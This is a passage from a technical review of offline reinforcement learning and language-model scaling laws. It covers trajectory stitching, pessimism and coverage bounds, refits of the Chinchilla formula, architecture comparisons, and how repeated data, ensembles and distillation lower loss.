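| Request for 15, with the route so far | not determined by the log | between 5 and 15 |
| Dynamic programming | E | 15 |

The maximum return from the same log therefore differs between learners. An imitator that uses the route predicts the recorded trips perfectly, because the route shows whether the traveller will go to C or to E. It has a lower loss than an imitator that ignores the route, but it also gets a lower return.

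The request for 15 works in the table only because a single road leaves A. If there were others, the log would contain no successful trip from A that could be used to choose between them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point moving around a wall. Some trajectories began at the start and moved upwards, while others began at the left and reached the goal. Decision Transformer failed completely, repeating the recorded trips from the start. A simpler network called RvS, which sees only the current state and the target, did almost as well as dynamic programming. Apparently it followed the usual behaviour until it reached a place where the target was informative. When the team added trajectories that left the start in the wrong direction, RvS failed too. The researchers concluded that such methods are "fundamentally limited by the quality of the best trajectories in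 the dataset", which is close to the best-demonstrator view for these learners.

The stitched paths in Chen and colleagues' network of 20 points seem to contradict this. A likely explanation is that a random walker's next step doesn't depend on where the walker has been, so the route contained no information that could mislead the model. The model also chose a new target at every point. Stitching may therefore be easier with random data than with data from people who each have their own destination.

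Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that researchers use "stitching" for several abilities. One is choosing a good path that is rare in the log, which becomes easier with more data. Another is connecting a start and a goal that no demonstrator ever connects, however long the log grows. To test the second ability, the team divided mazes into regions, kept each demonstrator within its own region, and had the learner travel from one region to another. Older maze tests had seemed to show that imitation methods could stitch, but the team found that most of the starts and goals in those tests already appeared together in the data.

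Decision Transformer and RvS both struggled on the new mazes. Training Decision Transformer on ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers made no difference. Ghugare and colleagues got much better results by changing the training examples. If one trajectory goes from A to B and another passes close to B on its way to E, their method adds an example that labels the first step from A as a step towards E. This improved both models on five of six maze tasks and, across all the tasks tested, raised success by up to 2.5 times. The added examples contained no new observations, so the information was already in the original log. Creating them requires a way to judge which states are close enough to count as the same place. The team used the plain numerical distance between states, which worked even for most of the tasks with images but may fail elsewhere.

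Later work mostly accepts that standard imitation methods don't stitch reliably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching "the central limitation" in its chapter on Decision Transformer. But dynamic programming may not be the only remedy. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds stitching to an imitation method by having it maximise the estimated probability of reaching the goal.

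In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), agents learned to move two boxes to their targets on a grid of 25 squares while a third box was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most methods that learned from the outcomes of whole trajectories, without temporal-difference learning, also managed this. The paper suggests that the networks represented related situations in similar ways. If so, some stitching can arise from ordinary generalisation, though results from a small grid are weak evidence of how often this happens in more complex settings.

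### How much the data must cover

Dynamic programming, however, can overestimate the value of actions that appear rarely in the log. Suppose the log also contains a single trip from B to F that happened to yield a reward of 12, although the road usually yields 2. A learner that picks the highest recorded average will choose F. In a long task, each such overestimate also raises the estimated value of every state that leads to it.

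The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each action's estimated value, with larger penalties for actions that have fewer records. If the penalty is 5 divided by the square root of the number of trips, the road to E scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 after 100 trips and the road to F scores 12 − 5 = 7 after one trip, so the learner chooses E.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves a performance guarantee for a pessimistic learner that depends on a coverage coefficient, C*. For each pair of a state and an action, the pair's share of the target policy's steps is divided by its share of the steps in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. In the log of 200 trips, each of the four roads accounts for a quarter of the steps. A traveller who goes from A through B to E takes two of those roads, each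 for half of the steps, so C* is 2. If nobody had taken the road from B to E, C* would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the learner's average shortfall against the target policy is at most

√(S · C* · H⁵ / N),

where S is the number of states, N is the number of recorded steps, and H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter. Four times as much data halves this bound. When the data come almost entirely from an expert, the bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N. The target is normally the best possible policy, but Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the analysis works for any other policy too. Nobody needs to have followed the target from start to finish, as long as the log contains each of its choices often enough.

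This result makes the conditional-structure view precise. The team also proved that when the data are not nearly all from an expert, no method's worst-case shortfall can shrink faster than 1/√N. But the guarantee for the pessimistic learner treats every state separately, so it is useful only when S is small compared with N. A game of chess or a page of text soon reaches a state that isn't in the data, and the learner has to generalise from similar states. The theorem doesn't show how well a neural network would do that.

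Training may also fail to reach the higher ceiling. When Chen and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of each trajectory, conservative Q-learning's score on one robot task fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming did better than Decision Transformer on mazes that required stitching, but worse on a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations.

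### When rewards are worth more than imitation

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the guarantees for the two approaches in tasks where no trajectory can earn more than 1. Without logarithms and constant factors, the bounds on the shortfall are:

- imitation: (C* − 1)H/2 + S·H/N
- pessimistic reinforcement learning: √(C*·S·H/N) + C*·S·H/N

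More data shrinks both terms for reinforcement learning, but only the second term for imitation. If C* is 1.01 and H is 100, imitation's first term stays at 0.5, half of the highest possible return. These are upper limits, so imitation may do much better in practice. The imitator in the analysis also chooses each action as often as the demonstrators did, so the comparison leaves out what a model could gain by voting.

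Picking the most common action in the records can even work better than using the rewards. For a single repeated decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the demonstrators choose the best action more than half the time, the expected loss of this method falls exponentially with the number of records. The guaranteed bound on the loss of their pessimistic learner, which uses the rewards, falls only as one over the square root of that number. If the demonstrators choose the best action less often, the most common action may be a worse one, and the rewards are then needed to identify the best.

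Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reinforcement learning has no advantage over behaviour cloning when all the data come from a perfect expert. The remaining errors occur in states the expert never visited, so the log contains no actions or rewards for them. Reinforcement learning can still do better on expert data if rewards come only at the end, or if the choice of action matters much in only a few states. They also found that, on long tasks, reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can beat imitating an expert. One plausible reason is that noisy data show what follows a mistake and how to recover from it. Expert data rarely do, which is also why errors accumulate in behaviour cloning.

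Imitation has also improved with scale. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) trained imitators for Atari games and for NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Their average return rose smoothly as their loss fell, so better prediction of the demonstrator's actions led to better play. Both views of the limit would predict this for a model that is still weaker than its demonstrator. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because an imitator with no excess loss plays exactly as well as the demonstrator when it samples actions from its predicted probabilities.

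### Text without reward labels

Ordinary text has no recorded rewards, so dynamic programming can't be applied to it directly. Someone first has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Scores from people would be new data, and scores from a model trained on the same texts may repeat the mistakes in those texts.

Some texts contain something like a return. Game records give the winner, program code may come with test results, and many online answers have votes. A prompt that says an excellent proof follows works much like a request for a high return, and it has the same weaknesses. Votes may reward charm or luck, and no record matches a description of a proof better than any in the data. These signals also tend to apply to a whole text, and in that setting conservative Q-learning did badly but Decision Transformer did not.

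Stitching is harder to carry over to text, because two authors rarely write the same page and then continue differently. A model can combine their texts only if it represents the idea they share in a similar way. Suppose one mathematician derives a lemma from an assumption, and another, in a different field and notation, derives a theorem from the same lemma. A model that represents both versions of the lemma alike could derive the theorem from the assumption, which neither mathematician did. Writing the lemma down would help, just as writing the film-maker's name helped the model that had to combine two experts' facts.

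But a language model also reads everything before the lemma, and those pages show which field the author works in. The best prediction is that the author will continue as others in that field do, just as the travellers from A always went on to C. Long contexts make this prediction more accurate. A model trained only to predict may therefore learn both halves of the argument but not join them unless a prompt makes the connection a likely next step.

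## What scaling laws attribute to data and to the model

When researchers train a model on facts they invented, they can tell how far it is from the best possible answer. They can't do this with ordinary text, but they can train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses. They can then use the formula to estimate how much of a model's loss comes from too little data and how much from too small a model.

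The best-known one appears in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E stands for the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α for the extra loss of the best transformer with only N parameters, and B/D^β for the extra loss from training on D tokens instead of an unlimited supply. If the model grows without limit while the data stay the same, A/N^α shrinks to nothing and the loss approaches E + B/D^β.

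One can always divide a loss into these parts, but Hoffmann and colleagues also assume that one part depends only on N and the other only on D, and that each falls as a power of its variable. Theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of about one half, but the fitted values were 0.34 for the model and 0.28 for the data. Halving the data term therefore takes about 12 times as many tokens, compared with four times as many if the exponent were one half.

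The results changed how developers spent their computing budgets. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had advised anyone with ten times more computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and it did better on a large range of tasks. By the formula, Gopher's data term was 0.25 and its model term 0.05, so it had far more to gain from text than from size. (These losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

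### One model, several divisions

With the published coefficients, Chinchilla's model term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083 and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163. On these figures, data accounts for two-thirds of the excess loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published coefficients were wrong. They read the results of 240 training runs off a colour-coded figure, to an accuracy of about 0.01, and refitted the same formula. In the new fit, the data term fell to 0.075, slightly less than the model term.

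Two mistakes explain the difference. The program that fitted the coefficients stopped too early because it averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, which the original team confirmed. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens.

The table shows the division for Chinchilla under each set of coefficients. The last row uses a fit from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which forced the two exponents to be equal and used results on C4, a public collection of web text. The totals in that row can't be compared with those in the other rows because the text is different. Rounding affects some of the last digits.

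| Fit | E | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss | Limit for an unlimited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 1.853 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 | 1.836 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 1.892 |
| C4 text | 1.869 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.025 | 1.947 |

According to both fits, a larger network trained in the same way on the same tokens could lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.08, which means giving the actual next token a probability about 8% higher on average. The fits differ in how much the loss would fall with more text. The refit's data term is 0.09 smaller than the original's, and its E, the loss that nothing could remove, is 0.13 larger. Much of the loss that the original fit attributed to a shortage of data is therefore part of E in the refit.

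The refit is the better guide because it implies that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the original team's two other methods and the ratio they used. The published coefficients imply about 70. The refit is still imprecise, because the standard error of E is 0.03, which is 40% of the data term.

The division also depends on the shape of the formula. Kaplan and colleagues had used one in which N and D interact:

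L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

With Kaplan and colleagues' coefficients, the predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens is 1.69. Unlimited parameters would lower this to 1.30 and unlimited data only to 1.68, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the model. This calculation extrapolates about 50 times beyond the largest models and datasets used to fit the formula. The data term, D, also has a different meaning here than in the 2022 formula. Kaplan and colleagues trained on each dataset until the loss on unseen text stopped falling, however many passes that took, whereas the 2022 formula describes roughly a single pass. Even so, the two formulas disagree about what limited Chinchilla. It was almost entirely model size according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, but model size and the amount of text about equally according to the refit.

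*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that keeps the separate exponents of the 2022 formula and adds an interaction between N and D. On one large grid of training runs, the new formula's errors were about half those of the 2022 formula within the fitted range and about a third when predicting larger models. On the runs furthest from the fitted range, it was hardly better than the 2022 formula. If N and D do interact, the loss cannot be divided uniquely between them, because the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model.

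Separating the two terms also takes more experiments than predicting the loss from total computation. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that researchers need near-optimal losses across a broad range of combinations of N and D, not only at the best combination for each compute budget. If they tune the small models well and the large ones badly, the effect of poor tuning will appear in the fit as an effect of model size.

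### What the constant stands for

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", but nobody has measured that entropy. Both fitted values of E, 1.69 and 1.82, are below the range of the colour scale on their plot of losses, which runs from 2 to 5. Each is an estimate of where the loss would level off if the curve kept its shape forever.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists fitted values for this kind of constant from 1.68 to 2.01, and uses 1.9. Some of the spread comes from differences in the text used, but the two fits to Hoffmann's runs differ by 0.12, which is more than Chinchilla's model term.

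Kaplan and colleagues left the constant out of their scaling laws. Their losses showed no sign of levelling off, although they knew the losses eventually had to, because text has some entropy. They noticed that two of their trends contradict each other past a certain compute budget, where the loss predicted from compute is lower than the loss predicted from the amount of text that efficient training would use. They conjectured that the crossing point, at about 1.7 nats per token, might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but warned that the numbers were highly uncertain.

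The fitted value of E can also include loss that is still falling slowly as models grow. Suppose that one part of the loss falls by 1% each time the model doubles in size. Between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the range in the 2022 experiments, it would fall by only about 8%. Most of it would probably be included in E, although a large enough model could remove it.

Some of the constant E may come from the type of model. If transformers of every practical size fail to predict something, such as the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, the resulting loss stays in E even if that output is deterministic. E also includes the loss from missing clues that lie outside the model's context window. It depends on how text is split into tokens too, since the loss is an average per token.

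There is also no single "natural text" for E to describe. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub and 0.86 on discussions from the website Hacker News. These losses are not entropies, but a difference of that size suggests that E would change a good deal with the mixture of texts.

The constant E is also the least reliable part of the formula, because it is the prediction for infinite size and infinite data, the furthest possible extrapolation from the experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the 2022 formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to runs that used less computation, its predictions for the remaining runs got worse as the gap in computation grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that their best results followed a slight curve instead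 of the straight line a power law predicts, and that projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones.

### Different architectures on the same text

If E and the data term depended only on the text, changing the architecture wouldn't change either. Comparing architectures can partly test this. If one architecture always reaches a given loss with half the computation of another, the worse one can match it by using twice as much, so they differ only in the computation they need. If the better one has a larger exponent, the worse one needs a growing multiple of its computation to match it. And if the better one has a lower constant, it can reach losses that the worse one can't reach with any amount of computation.

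In the earliest large comparison, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained two kinds of network on subsets of a billion-word collection, ranging from 0.1% to 40% of it. One was the LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The other was the recurrent highway network, which has a considerably different internal structure. They chose the best model size for each subset. The loss fell with the amount of data at almost exactly the same rate for both networks, with a power-law exponent of 0.0656, so doubling the text lowered the loss by about 4%.

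The training algorithm had the same kind of effect. For networks trained to predict single characters, switching to the Adam optimiser on the same text lowered the loss by about 5% and left the exponent nearly unchanged. At that exponent, getting the same improvement from data would take about 1.7 times as much text.

But both of these networks were recurrent, so the similarity may not extend to other designs. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. A transformer can use any earlier token it has been given, while an LSTM has to rely on what it kept in memory. If the LSTM has lost earlier information, later tokens that depend on it are harder to predict.

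Gundlach and colleagues measured how this difference changes with scale. They trained small models (at most 29 million parameters) on C4, subtracted the assumed constant of 1.9 from the losses, and fitted the difference as a power of the computation used. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer in the style of 2017, and 0.067 for an LSTM. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the difference by 19% for the modern transformer and by 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the constant, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats.

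Most later refinements to the transformer, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding position, changed the computation needed but barely changed the exponent. The switch from LSTMs to transformers did change the exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 budgets. That figure is extrapolated from very small models. If the true gap between the exponents is a quarter larger, their estimate for all the progress since 2012 rises from a factor of 3,360 to 35,860, and if the gap is a quarter smaller, it falls to 485. They also note that researchers know much less about tuning large LSTMs than about tuning transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

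Other comparisons also suggest that models differ in more than the amount of computation they need. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, studied ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale. This couldn't happen if each architecture needed a fixed multiple of another's computation, because their curves would never cross. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) found the same family of scaling laws across different architectures and datasets, but with exponents that depended on the training algorithm and regularisation. The dependence on the training algorithm is hard to reconcile with the optimiser results of Hestness and colleagues, and with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who also saw little difference in exponent between two optimisers.

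It is still unclear whether architecture changes the constant. When Gundlach and colleagues let the constant vary between 1.3 and 2.2, the best value was close to 1.9 for the LSTM and for both transformers. This is only weak evidence that they share a limit, because the models were too far from it for a difference to show. The lower of the two thresholds in the comparison corresponds to a loss of 4.4, more than twice the constant.

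### Whether every model converges on its dataset

James Betker, who was training generative models at OpenAI, went much further in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He wrote that almost every model with enough parameters and training time converges to the same point when trained on the same data. He reported that large image generators produced the same images even when their networks were quite different, or when one generated a picture piece by piece and another started from noise and gradually removed it. He concluded that a model's behaviour depends on its dataset and "nothing else". In his view, the architecture, settings and optimiser only affect how efficiently a model uses computation to approximate the data.

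Betker published no measurements, and the claim is hard to refute because it requires "enough" parameters and training, so one can always say that a model that differs needed more of them. The claim can also be read in two ways, with different implications for a limited dataset.

On one reading, models converge on the training data itself. A model that perfectly fits ten throws of the bent coin gives heads a probability of 70%, the observed frequency, even though the true probability is 90%. Similarly, a large enough language model trained for long enough can memorise its texts. Many different networks could memorise the same texts and still disagree about every sentence that isn't in them.

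On the other reading, models converge on the distribution that produced the data. This is plausible when data is so plentiful that nearly every example is new, because there is only one true distribution and every capable learner gets closer to it. With a limited dataset, the result also depends on how the learner fills the gaps. Kim and colleagues' recipes levelled off at different estimated losses on the same 200 million tokens (discussed in the next section). If those estimates are right, the settings and the averaging of models changed the lowest loss the recipes could reach, not only how efficiently they approached it.

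A comparison close to Betker's examples is between ordinary language models, which write text from left to right, and diffusion language models, which fill it in over several rounds. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* reports that the two have similar scaling exponents, but that for a given amount of compute, the best diffusion model is smaller and trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule prescribes. This fits the idea that the two designs differ mainly in how much compute they need. But neither similar exponents nor equal losses would show that two models make the same predictions, since one might do better on arithmetic and the other on names.

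Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the importance of data and model more directly by combining training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Losses on different collections can't be compared, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newest data helped as much as 12 times more computation, and the newest recipe helped as much as 3.7 times more. Adding the separate effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so improvements to one rarely depended on the other.

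These results support a weak form of Betker's claim, that the data matter more than the recipe, but not "nothing else", because the recipe also made a difference. They also come from models far smaller than commercial ones, with a single run for each combination in the grid. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room for poor text as well as good, and they say much of the work on models made larger training runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a smaller effect of data, no more than a factor of 3, because most older web collections were within that range of one another in experiments, though they call the estimate highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, however, raises the possibility that better data account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

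The scaling formula can't show this kind of improvement, because D only counts tokens. Most of the collections that Patel and Han used are selections from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Much of the gain from "data" therefore came from choosing better among pages that were already available, and one could equally call that an improvement in training. Some of the newer filters use a classifier trained to pick text that improves a model's performance, so they also add information about which texts are useful.

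### From loss to capability

A forecaster can infer little about what a model can do from a loss of 1.94. In 2023, Epoch AI proposed linking loss to capability through the Direct Approach, which estimates how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a person's.

An ideal judge knows both the true probability of each token and the probability the model gives it. By comparing how well the two predict a text, the judge can estimate the odds that a person, rather than the model, wrote it. If a person did, each token adds, on average, the model's excess loss to the log odds that the author is human. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes 4.6 nats. The judge needs about 19 tokens if Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.247, as the published coefficients imply, and about 29 if it is 0.157, as the refit implies.

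Real judges are much less efficient, so the method adjusts for how much slower people are. The forecaster then picks a demanding piece of writing, such as a scientific paper, and calculates how much computation would make a model's version indistinguishable from a human's over its full length. A model could be useful long before it reached that standard, so the result is a rough upper limit on the computation required.

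The result is extremely sensitive to the fit. For the ideal judge to need 1,000 tokens, the excess loss has to fall to 0.0046. This takes about 9 × 10^34 operations with the published coefficients and 2 × 10^32 with the refit, a difference of about 400 times, though both fits use the same experiments. Even with the refit, the best use of that much compute would require 20 quadrillion tokens, about 15,000 times Chinchilla's training data. With the data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the excess can't fall that far under the formula. If the model were unlimited in size, the ideal judge would still need only 28 tokens with the published coefficients and 61 with the refit.

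These figures all assume that E is the true entropy. If a better predictor could remove part of E, the judge can use that part too and will recognise the model sooner, however small the fitted excess becomes. The calculation also covers only a judge reading human text. When the model writes, its text may drift into contexts where its predictions are worse, and the training loss doesn't measure how easily a judge would notice.

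An average can also hide where the errors are. One model might have an excess of 0.0046 per token over 1,000 tokens because it is slightly inaccurate everywhere. Another might have the same excess because it predicts 999 tokens perfectly but gives the decisive step of an argument a hundredth of the probability it should have. The judge needs about the same amount of text in both cases, but only the first model could reliably write the paper. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smoothly falling loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in a model's abilities.

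Excess loss also compares a model with human writing. A model whose writing nobody can tell from that of scientists has matched them, but its excess loss doesn't show whether someone could prompt it to do better than they did. Since 2023, loss has become a less complete guide to how well finished systems perform. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which a formula fitted to text prediction doesn't cover.

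## How far training can be pushed on the same data

Most scaling laws describe models trained on each text about once. If there is no new text, developers can still make the model larger, train it on the same text again, or train several models and combine them. If these methods lower the loss, some of the original loss was due to the model and how it was trained rather than a shortage of text.

### What a repeated pass is worth

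*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) measured how useful repeated text is for training. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same data. The first few repetitions were almost as good as new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

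Later passes were worth less. The team described the decline with a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have had the same effect:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the dataset in new text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and 100 passes are worth almost 16 times. No number of passes is worth more than that. Extra parameters lost their value even faster, so the team advised spending more of any additional computation on passes than on size.

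The factor of 16 describes one training recipe, so it isn't necessarily a limit set by the data. In the experiments, too many passes or parameters eventually made the loss rise, which the formula can't reproduce. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 fit left out most of the runs that overfitted. Muennighoff's team expected that suitable regularisation could prevent the rise in loss, and Kim and colleagues tested this idea two years later.

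### Lower floors from the same text

In Kim and colleagues' experiments on 200 million tokens, larger models eventually did worse under the standard recipe, but with much heavier weight decay, models again improved steadily with size. The table gives the lowest loss, in nats, that the team measured or predicted for each recipe. The last column compares the geometric mean probability each recipe gives the actual next token with the standard recipe's.

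| Recipe | What grows without limit | Loss | Probability of next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best settings | nothing | 3.75 | 1 |
| Heavy weight decay | parameters | 3.43 | 1.38 times |
| Averaging 300M-parameter models | number of models | 3.34 | 1.51 times |
| The same, retuned for averaging | number of models | 3.27 | 1.62 times |
| Averaging ever larger models | both | 3.17 | 1.79 times |

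Every value in the rows below the first is an asymptote, so nobody has trained a model that reached it by that route. The extrapolation to 3.43 is short, because the fitted curve, 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43 with N in billions of parameters, puts a model of 1.4 billion parameters within 0.04 of that limit. The extrapolation to 3.17 is longer. For each of four model sizes, the team averaged up to five models and estimated the loss for an unlimited number. It then fitted a second curve through those four estimates to predict the loss for models of unlimited size.

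The team estimated how much data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss as the improved ones. It would need 2.29 times as much to match heavy weight decay and 5.17 times as much to match the joint recipe in the last row. The gains were somewhat smaller for the best models the team actually trained. Matching a single model with 1.4 billion parameters would take 2.09 times as much data, and matching an average of five such models would take 3.75 times as much.

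### Why several models beat one

Suppose one model gives the next word a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.1. Their surprises are 0.92 and 2.30 nats, which average 1.61. The average of their probabilities is 0.25, which has a surprise of 1.39. Averaging the probabilities never gives a higher surprise than the average of the models' surprises, and it helps more when the models disagree. Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result, but the same guarantee holds.

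Averaging the models' predictions cancels errors that differ between them. These errors come from chance in training, since the models learn from the same text and differ only in their starting parameters and the order in which they see it. The team found that changing either one alone produced most of the benefit.

Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li to explain why one large model doesn't gain as much as an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. An example often has several features that each suggest the right answer. For instance, a reader can recognise a recipe by its verbs or its quantities. A single network tends to rely on one feature and fails where that feature is missing, while separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. The theory would also explain why the best ensemble members were not the best individual models.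 The best members trained for about twice as many passes over the data with half the weight decay, so each overfitted more.

Averaging the outputs of three models with 300 million parameters each gave a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. At least with this recipe, adding parameters to one network therefore can't replace the variety that comes from training several.

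### Students that outperform their teachers

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had the ensemble generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The new model, with 300 million parameters, had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without distillation.

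The student is a small network, but its loss is also below 3.43, the predicted limit for networks of unlimited size trained directly on the text. Its parameters could therefore represent a better predictor than the one ordinary training produced.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the ensemble with a single teacher of the student's own size. The student still beat its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 limit. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, which only forbids adding facts about the world, and the student also trained on the real text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the procedure implicitly averages the teacher and the freshly initialised student. Other researchers have found that models deteriorate when they train on model output, and Kim and colleagues credit the real text in the mixture with preventing this.

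### How much of the shortage was in the learner

Fitting a scaling formula only to the standard recipe would make much of its loss look like a shortage of data. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves for the different recipes level off between 1.89 and 1.96 with unlimited text. If the true floor is 1.9, the standard recipe's loss on 200 million tokens is 1.85 above it, and the joint recipe's is 1.27 above it. About a third of the standard recipe's excess loss was therefore due to a weakness of the learner.

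A better recipe might remove more of the remaining excess loss, and the fits also give an estimate of how much new text would help. As the data increased, loss fell at nearly the same rate for all three recipes, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. At that rate, halving the joint recipe's excess would take about 19 times as much text. If the rates and the final floors really are equal, switching to a better recipe lowers loss as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the dataset. Kim and colleagues call these estimates noisy, and the largest dataset in the fits is hundreds of times smaller than Chinchilla's.

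Models with lower loss also did better on tests. The best ensemble beat the best model trained without heavy weight decay by an average of 9% on three benchmarks of everyday physical reasoning and school science. The team chose its recipes by loss before running these tests, so it could not have tuned the recipes to them. But the tests are easy, and the experiment can't show whether a better recipe would also produce skills that the people who wrote the training text lacked.

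In a test closer to practical use, Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. They compared the results with those of a model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens.

| Training on mathematical text | Average on three maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
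| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with repeated passes | 35.8% |
| Average of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

The team counts this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the usual settings, and smaller batches alone raised the score by almost four points on the smaller dataset. Better settings might have raised the score on the larger dataset too, so the true saving could be much smaller. Heavy weight decay, which helped a lot when training from scratch, didn't help here.

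### Smaller batches and fresh sequences

Kim and colleagues' recipes could also be improved. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) examined choices that the earlier work had fixed, starting with the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each parameter update. Smaller batches give a noisier estimate of which way the parameters should move. This noise can hinder training in a single pass over the data, but when text is repeated, it seems to keep the model from fitting accidental details.

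Min trained models on one billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64 because the extra updates eventually led to overfitting.

Changing the order of the text between passes also lowered the loss. Training programs usually pack documents into sequences of equal length, and Kim and colleagues showed their models the same sequences in the same order on every pass. With batches of 64, Min got a loss of 3.011 this way, 2.977 by shuffling the sequences, and 2.971 by repacking the documents into new sequences for each pass. Repacking helped more with large batches. Two changes to the parameters that represent tokens, one of which was applying weight decay to them, lowered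 the loss further to 2.946.

These changes also raised the number of useful passes. With the original large batches, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did best after 8 passes. This rose to 20 when Min tuned the batch size and to 32 with the full recipe. For a 153-million-parameter model, the best number rose from 40 to 112 and then to 240. The 2023 estimate that repetition loses most of its value after about 16 passes therefore depends on how the model is trained, not only on the text.

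Heavy weight decay seems to partly substitute for other precautions. At the best batch size, Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a weight decay of only 0.3, three times the usual value. Kim and colleagues had used 3.2 for a model of similar size, but with a fifth as much text. Min also found that weight decay matters more when data are scarcer, so the two results are compatible.

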